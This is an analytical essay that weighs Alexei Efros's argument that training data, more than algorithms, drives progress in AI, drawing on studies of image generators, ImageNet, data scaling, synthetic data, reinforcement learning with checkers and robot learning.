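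The demonstration shows that none of the three designs is necessary for drawing a squirrel, but it is weak evidence of how good they are relative to each other. If the systems failed independently on 10%, 20% and 30% of prompts, all three would succeed on about half of prompts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504), even though one fails three times as often as another. They would be even more likely to all succeed on an easy prompt. The three systems were also successful examples of their approaches, and designs that had failed on large datasets would not have been available for comparison.

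Efros then showed a graph by Taesung Park in which image quality depended mainly on a model's capacity, which Efros describes as its room for storing training data. That fits his view of what generators do. But capacity depends on the model and the computing budget, so if the models were trained on the same data, the graph shows that something other than data matters.

### Are generative models data stores?

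Efros and his colleagues have also worked on data attribution, which means estimating which training examples influenced a particular output. The direct way would be to delete a picture, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing that for each of the five billion pictures in the collection they used is impractical, so researchers estimate the influence instead. Efros's example was a generated picture of a green creature made of leaves and vines bursting out of the ground. Seeing the training pictures estimated to be most influential, many of which looked like paintings, made the result seem less mysterious. He suggested that the generator was doing something like linear interpolation, or blending, between pictures it was trained on.

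Attribution shows that the training pictures contained suitable material. It can't show how much the algorithm contributed, because it divides all the credit among the pictures and gives none to the method that combined them.

A project called weights2weights applies the blending idea to the models themselves. Efros and his co-authors took Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and made about 60,000 copies, each further trained to draw one particular person. They treated each copy's weights as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space, and looked for the main directions in which the points differed. They could then write a new model as

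θ = θ̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where θ is the new model's list of weights, θ̄ is the average list, each v is one of those directions and each c says how far to go along it. Random values of c gave a model of a person who doesn't exist. Adding a "beard" direction gave that person a beard in every picture. Efros was not among the 60,000 people, but by solving for the values that matched a photograph of him, the researchers obtained a model that could draw him in any number of new pictures.

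Efros stressed that combining weights in this way needs no further training, though making the 60,000 models required training, as did making Stable Diffusion before them. He also pointed out that researchers in the 1990s had blended pictures of faces directly. About 200 faces were enough to reconstruct almost anyone's, but the technique didn't really work for anything else. He said blending weights does work for other subjects. The newer project has more data, but it also blends trained networks instead of pictures, so it doesn't show which change made blending work more widely.

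In May 2025 Efros generalized these ideas in the abstract of his lecture *The joys of Generative Models as Data Stores*, published by MIAI (2025), an AI institute in Grenoble. He proposes that it is more natural to see generative AI as a kind of data storage than as intelligent agents, with the store containing both the data and the means of searching, retrieving and interpolating it. He compares it to the internet, whose revolution was "driven by Data but enabled by effective search". The comparison gives the algorithm a real role, since the internet would be of little use without search.

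The mathematics of diffusion provides a strong reply. During training, a diffusion model sees pictures with noise added and learns to guess the clean originals. For a finite set of training pictures x₁, x₂, …, we can write down the best possible guess from a noisy picture x:

best guess = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and the w's add up to 1. The best guess is an average of the training pictures in which closer ones count for more. As the noise shrinks to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest picture. A model that learned its task perfectly would therefore reproduce training pictures, much like an elaborate nearest-neighbour search. Real generators can produce new pictures because their networks don't reach this optimum, and how they deviate from it depends on the network's design and training. So even if a generator is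 a data store, what it produces between the stored pictures depends on the algorithm.

The proposal fits language models less well. As Patel pointed out to Sutton, some have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, so they had no stored solutions to retrieve. If working out a long proof counts as "searching" the store, then searching includes much of what people mean by reasoning, and the contrast with intelligent agents is hard to maintain.

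### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest came much closer to a fixed-data test, because all entrants had the same 1.2 million training pictures, labelled with 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won by a wide margin. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet pictures. An average of five networks trained only on the contest pictures had an error of 16.4%, so the extra data explains at most about one point of the 11-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up.

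This is a large algorithmic effect, and it counts against the strong form of Efros's historical claim. But Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, note that researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas behind such networks by the 1990s, and that nobody appreciated their strengths until large datasets and powerful computers arrived after 2000. They add that the networks at first failed to detect objects in PASCAL, a dataset almost a hundred times smaller than ImageNet, presumably because it was too small, and succeeded once researchers pretrained them on ImageNet. The new algorithm's advantage therefore depended on having enough data, so the effects of algorithm and data were not additive. Computing power also differed between entries, since AlexNet trained on graphics processors.

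Using the same dataset doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019), Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues argue that the standard datasets happened to suit neural networks. They reviewed tests of older, hand-designed algorithms for picking out distinctive points in a picture, and found that each worked well only within its own range of camera settings. They then recovered the settings for nearly 60% of the pictures in COCO, a popular dataset of everyday scenes. Almost 90% of those pictures had very short exposures and low to moderate light sensitivity, settings that barely overlapped with those that suited the older algorithms. Networks trained on COCO had learned to work with such pictures.

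The argument is a useful warning, but Tsotsos and colleagues call their test limited, and they didn't rerun the old contests with more suitable pictures. The argument also applies only partly to ImageNet in 2012. The runner-up used hand-designed features, but it trained its classifiers on the contest's pictures, so it could also adapt to them.

### What more data adds

To measure the effect of data, one has to keep the algorithm and enlarge the dataset. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, did this with JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million pictures. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. They trained the same 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects. Performance rose with the logarithm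 of the number of pictures:

performance ≈ a + b log D

Each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points, so the dataset had to grow exponentially for scores to rise steadily. On COCO, the network scored 34.3 for object detection after training on ImageNet and 36.7 after training on JFT-300M, which has 250 times as many pictures. That gain of 2.4 points is roughly one point per tenfold increase.

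Sun and colleagues saw this as encouraging for the use of more data. The improvement was larger than other researchers had recently obtained by doubling the number of layers in a network. Sun's team thought it would have been larger still with different training settings, because theirs had been developed for a million pictures. But the experiment didn't hold compute fixed. Each network went through its pictures four times, so the one with 300 million pictures got 30 times as much training as the one with 10 million.

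They also found that larger networks benefited more from the data. Moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised the detection score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and by 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier group had trained on 100 million Flickr pictures and seen performance level off. Sun and colleagues attributed this mainly to smaller networks and partly to less varied pictures.

Yuille and Liu doubted that any dataset could be large enough. They imagined a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as camera angle, lighting and texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, it could draw 10³⁹ different pictures, while a person sees only about a billion images a year. They also cited a network trained on ImageNet whose precision score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the viewing angle.

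This count matters only if a system has to learn each combination separately. A system that learned the effect of each setting on its own would have 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values to learn. Yuille and Liu similarly expected the solution to involve methods that build scenes from reusable parts, and thought it highly unlikely that the neural networks of 2018 could handle that many combinations. Image generators have since weakened that forecast, because they readily draw combinations that nobody has photographed. Efros used a penguin in outer space as an example, and said that generators handle rare cases better than nearest-neighbour methods because they can combine material from different sources. If both methods had the same pictures, that advantage would come from the algorithm.

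A large dataset can also be unrepresentative. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise which dataset a picture came from, and also showed that systems that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the classification test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), using three much larger and more varied collections. Their network identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so even these collections evidently differ in recognisable ways. Sun and colleagues cite two further studies, one co-written by Efros, in which adding categories at random tended to make the trained network worse. These results are evidence against treating the amount of data as a measure of its value, but they support Efros's broader point that researchers should pay attention to what they train on.

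### Algorithmic progress in language models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated this from published results for models built between 2012 and 2023. It accounts for each model's size and the amount of text it trained on, and attributes the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. A gain from choosing better text would therefore count as algorithmic, although Efros would credit it to data.

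Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this improvement, which they estimated at a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a factor of 10. Adding innovations that other researchers had measured still left the total below 100. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, at several scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

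Their finding also complicates the fixed-data test, because two algorithms can perform about equally well in a small experiment and differ greatly in a large one. A tie like those Efros describes may therefore not hold at a larger scale.

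## Using the amount of data to predict what AI will do

In September 2024 Efros ranked four kinds of data to illustrate his rule that available data is the best predictor of success. Text came first, with two thousand years of writing stored on the internet, and language models worked very well. Fewer images were available, and image generation was "getting pretty good". There was little useful video data so far, and video models were worse than image models. Robotics had "basically no data", and he said it just didn't work.

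He was describing systems that already existed, so the ranking shows that the rule fitted the facts of 2024 but doesn't show that it can predict. The rule also depends heavily on what "useful" means. People had uploaded enormous amounts of video by then, and later, in *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?*, Efros called the supply of images, video and robot data infinite. A forecaster who calls video scarce has to say what makes a video useful before seeing whether the models work, because otherwise no result could prove the rule wrong.

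### Moravec's paradox

Efros thinks the rule helps explain Moravec's paradox, which is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It is the observation, from the 1980s, that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Efros showed a photograph of Garry Kasparov losing to the chess computer Deep Blue, with a man sitting opposite to move the computer's pieces. Almost thirty years later, he said, no robot could reliably do that man's job. His explanation is that hardly anyone has recorded hand movements in a form that a machine can learn from.

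This accounts for the hands better than for the chess, which Deep Blue won by search and not by learning from plentiful data.

Whether robot data is scarce also depends on how much current algorithms need. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. The hardware can evidently do more than its current software achieves, and a better learner needs little practice. A common reply is that evolution gave people the missing experience. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution could have supplied a good way of learning but not the learned weights. If he is right, the shortage of robot data is the same problem as the inefficiency of the algorithms that learn from it.

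### The forecast that barely mentioned data

Efros offered his rule as a corrective to the long document whose word cloud he had shown at the start of the lecture. He didn't name it, but it was very probably a 165-page essay that a former OpenAI employee published in June 2024. The essay's date, length and vocabulary all fit his description. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called it a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations.

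In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) devoted about four pages to "the data wall". He noted that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large crawl of the web contained only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but he cited research in which the benefit had almost vanished after 16 passes. He saw a real chance that progress would stall.

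He guessed that it wouldn't, because developers would find ways for models to learn more from less data. A language model in training goes through a mathematics textbook once, quickly, whereas a student reads a few pages, attempts the exercises, fails and tries again. He also pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned first by imitating human games and then by playing millions of games against itself. He wrote that finding the equivalent of that second step for language models was a key research problem.

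### Has text run out?

Efros said in the lecture that language models had almost run out of text, with only Twitter and Reddit left. At the press conference, Mihai reported, he went further, saying "we've used it all up".

That was premature. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion. Each corpus is about a tenth of the estimated stock. The estimate was multiplied by two to five because models can train on the same text repeatedly, and without that adjustment the share is between a fifth and a half. Villalobos and his co-authors had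 wrongly predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that forecast partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than they had assumed.

But good text is getting harder to find. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on AI companies buying up old books, describes single orders of up to a million volumes. The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

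Better training can get more out of a limited amount of data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. They retuned the training, mainly by strengthening a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation, and this cut one model's prediction error from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added copies of each passage with random words hidden. In slightly larger experiments, they estimated that adding these copies helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Algorithms can apparently replace some data, but 1.3 is a modest factor and these models were tiny by current standards.

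Efros's inference that little more would come from text has held up less well than his claim about the supply of text. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalled predicting that the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. His prediction was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September. The following month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The models still worked in text, but much of the improvement came from a kind of training that needs no new human writing for each example.

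### Can a model make its own data?

Efros based his objection to synthetic data, that a model's output adds no new information, on Claude Shannon's theory of information. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, makes the objection precise. Let W be the facts about the world, D the training data and Y the output of a model that learned about W only through D. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any. Efros spoke of needing "extra entropy", but entropy alone isn't enough, since a random-number generator supplies any amount of it and teaches nothing.

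The theorem is correct, but it limits only information, and a result can be useful without adding any. A large number fully determines its prime factors, so writing them down adds no information in Shannon's sense, but finding them can take years of computation. Similarly, a model can use compute to work out consequences of what it has read, and a later model can learn from the results.

The theorem also stops applying once something outside the model tests its output. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does this. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by running code or comparing a final answer with the known one. The training procedure then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with other problems. If a fraction p of attempts pass, a pass carries log₂(1/p) bits, a failure carries log₂(1/(1−p)),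 and the average verdict carries

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1−p) log₂(1/(1−p))

| Share of attempts that pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In mathematics, these bits come from calculation, because the verdict follows from the axioms. They are new to the model only because it could not reliably work out the verdict itself. When the check is a laboratory measurement, the bits are also new information about the world.

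Reinforcement learning provides little information for the amount of text the model has to generate. The largest model that Xu and colleagues trained had an average error of about 3.3 per token, which converts to 4.8 bits. Passing a task that a model solves 1 time in 16 provides only 4 bits, less than one token of ordinary text did for that model, and the attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Tasks that the model almost never solves provide almost no information. Patel concludes that developers first need large numbers of expert demonstrations to give the model some chance of success, and willdepue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that hard tasks for reinforcement learning are also becoming scarce.

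This success can be read as refuting Efros's rule, because compute and a checker produced large gains while the stock of human text, from which he expected little more, barely changed. It can also be read as showing that checkers are a new source of data. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good examples, and Efros already counts human ratings as data, so he could reasonably count a checker's output as well. The second reading preserves the rule but makes it much less useful for forecasting. If compute can produce data, forecasters cannot estimate the amount available from the size of the internet. They have to ask whether results on the task can be checked easily and reliably, a question Efros did not include in his 2024 rule. He did say that his bet on real data might be wrong, and it was wrong for checkable tasks.

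His scepticism holds up better when there is no checker. Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Arcee AI used synthetic text for over 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens for its Trinity Large model. These models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which choice was better. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, reports that purely synthetic training data often does worse than mixtures that keep some human text.

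Some "synthetic" datasets also contain a good deal of human knowledge. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a system that a New York cancer hospital and Snorkel AI built to find patients with a particular type of cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules that software used to label medical records, so the information in the labels came from the specialists. They refined the rules against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand, and the resulting model was 93% accurate.

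### Novelty outside closed systems

Efros did not expect the originality that programs show in chess to carry over to the arts, where "the search space is, in fact, infinite". The space of possible proofs is also infinite. Yet Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof contains a completely new construction. Mathematics, like chess, has an exact test of success, and that seems to matter more than the size of the search space.

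In his 2023 slides, Efros predicted that language models would answer 95% of our e-mails and write bad poetry and mass-market romance novels, but he doubted that this kind of engineering would produce a Borges or a Bach. The mathematical results don't contradict this forecast about the arts, which is harder to check because there is no agreed test for a great story.

### Simulators, video and robots

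Efros rejected synthetic data except when it comes from a really good simulator, and robots offer a partial test of that exception. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), the robotics entrepreneur Nikita Rudin credited simulation and reinforcement learning with rapid progress in walking, though he didn't consider walking solved. Adding cameras made it much harder to transfer skills from the simulator to a real robot. This fits Efros's contrast between smoke and tree bark, since short equations can describe how a leg moves but not what a kitchen looks like.

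Robots still learn to handle objects mostly from recorded examples, and they are improving with more of them. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations. Performance in new settings rose roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that its larger GEN-0 models kept improving with up to 270,000 hours of recordings, while those with a billion weights stopped learning from new data.

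Efros was therefore right that robotics would trail the other fields and that data would help. But Patel writes that even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. Someone also has to record the "infinite supply" of data. 姚 reports that Mecka AI recruits ordinary people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, and sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots.

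AI-generated video has improved a great deal since the lecture. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, could generate short clips with matching speech and sound effects, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed that September. Efros hoped for this, but it doesn't test his ranking, because he gave no common measure of quality or even of quantity. Villalobos and colleagues count an image as about 30 tokens of text. Efros and his co-authors, training a large vision model in 2023, turned 1.68 billion images into 420 billion tokens, or about 250 each. Whether the world has more image data than text can depend on how many tokens an image counts as.

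### The gelato bet

Efros had already made a forecast with a deadline about unlabelled images, and it proved wrong. In 2014 a system called R-CNN got the best results at finding objects in the PASCAL photographs. Its network had first trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, which surprised Efros because the two datasets label different things. He wondered whether the labels had helped or only the extra pictures had.

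On 23 September 2014, Efros bet Jitendra Malik, a colleague at Berkeley, that within a year some method would match R-CNN on PASCAL without any extra human labels. If he won, Malik would buy him a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla (Efros, *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later*). No method succeeded in time, but the work helped to start a field, and four papers on self-supervised learning appeared at a leading vision conference in December 2015. One of them, *Unsupervised Visual Representation* (Doersch, 2015), which Efros co-wrote, took pairs of patches from a picture and trained a network to predict where one lay relative to the other. Using this network improved R-CNN significantly compared with starting from random weights, but it did not replace the labels.

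The gap closed about four years later than Efros had predicted. Goyal (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, mentioned the bet and noted that the hope behind it was still unfulfilled. Late that year, Kaiming He and colleagues, in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, reported better results than labelled ImageNet training on seven detection and segmentation tasks, some of them on PASCAL.

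The bet is evidence against using data availability to predict when something will work. Unlabelled photographs were abundant in 2014, and one of the 2019 paper's two training sets was ImageNet's pictures without their labels. The main change was in the method. In his slides, Efros credits better ways of learning to compare pictures and better ways of altering them during training, such as cropping. He adds that choosing the alterations is itself a form of supervision, since a person decides which differences the network should ignore.

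### What the rule implies for forecasts based on compute

Forecasts that extrapolate compute also assume something about data. In the usual recipe for language models, developers get the best result from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per weight, so N = D/20. Substituting this into C ≈ 6ND gives

C ≈ 0.3D², so D ≈ √(C/0.3)

A hundred times more compute therefore requires ten times more text. For 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, close to the 5 × 10²⁸ that Villalobos and colleagues calculated. They expected developers to reach that level in 2028. Developers could then keep enlarging the model while training on the same text, which the researchers thought might allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

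Efros's rule is most useful here as a reminder to forecast each field separately. More chips can help every field, but they don't produce recordings of factory work or surgery. He also neglects better algorithms and ways to check a model's answers, which is a weakness when predicting progress. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay with events up to May 2026 and found its forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The essay predicted, for example, that models would use more computation while working out an answer.

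Forethought argues that data limits would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. AI systems that had become good at AI research could look for a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. Learning algorithms transfer well between tasks even though trained networks don't, and the same algorithm was used to master both chess and Go. Companies could then gather enough examples of most jobs within months. Forethought accepts that progress would slow once AI needed better examples than human experts can provide.

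The argument depends on how much more efficient learning can become. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about 160,000 times larger, so there seems to be plenty of room to improve, but nobody has shown that a machine can close most of that gap.

In October 2023, Efros told Quanta Magazine that researchers he respected had raised valid concerns about AI, but that nuclear war and climate change were much more pressing. Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before, and he said that AI was "fractions of a percent" of his worry compared with Putin and the climate. His comments on these risks did not mention limits on data.
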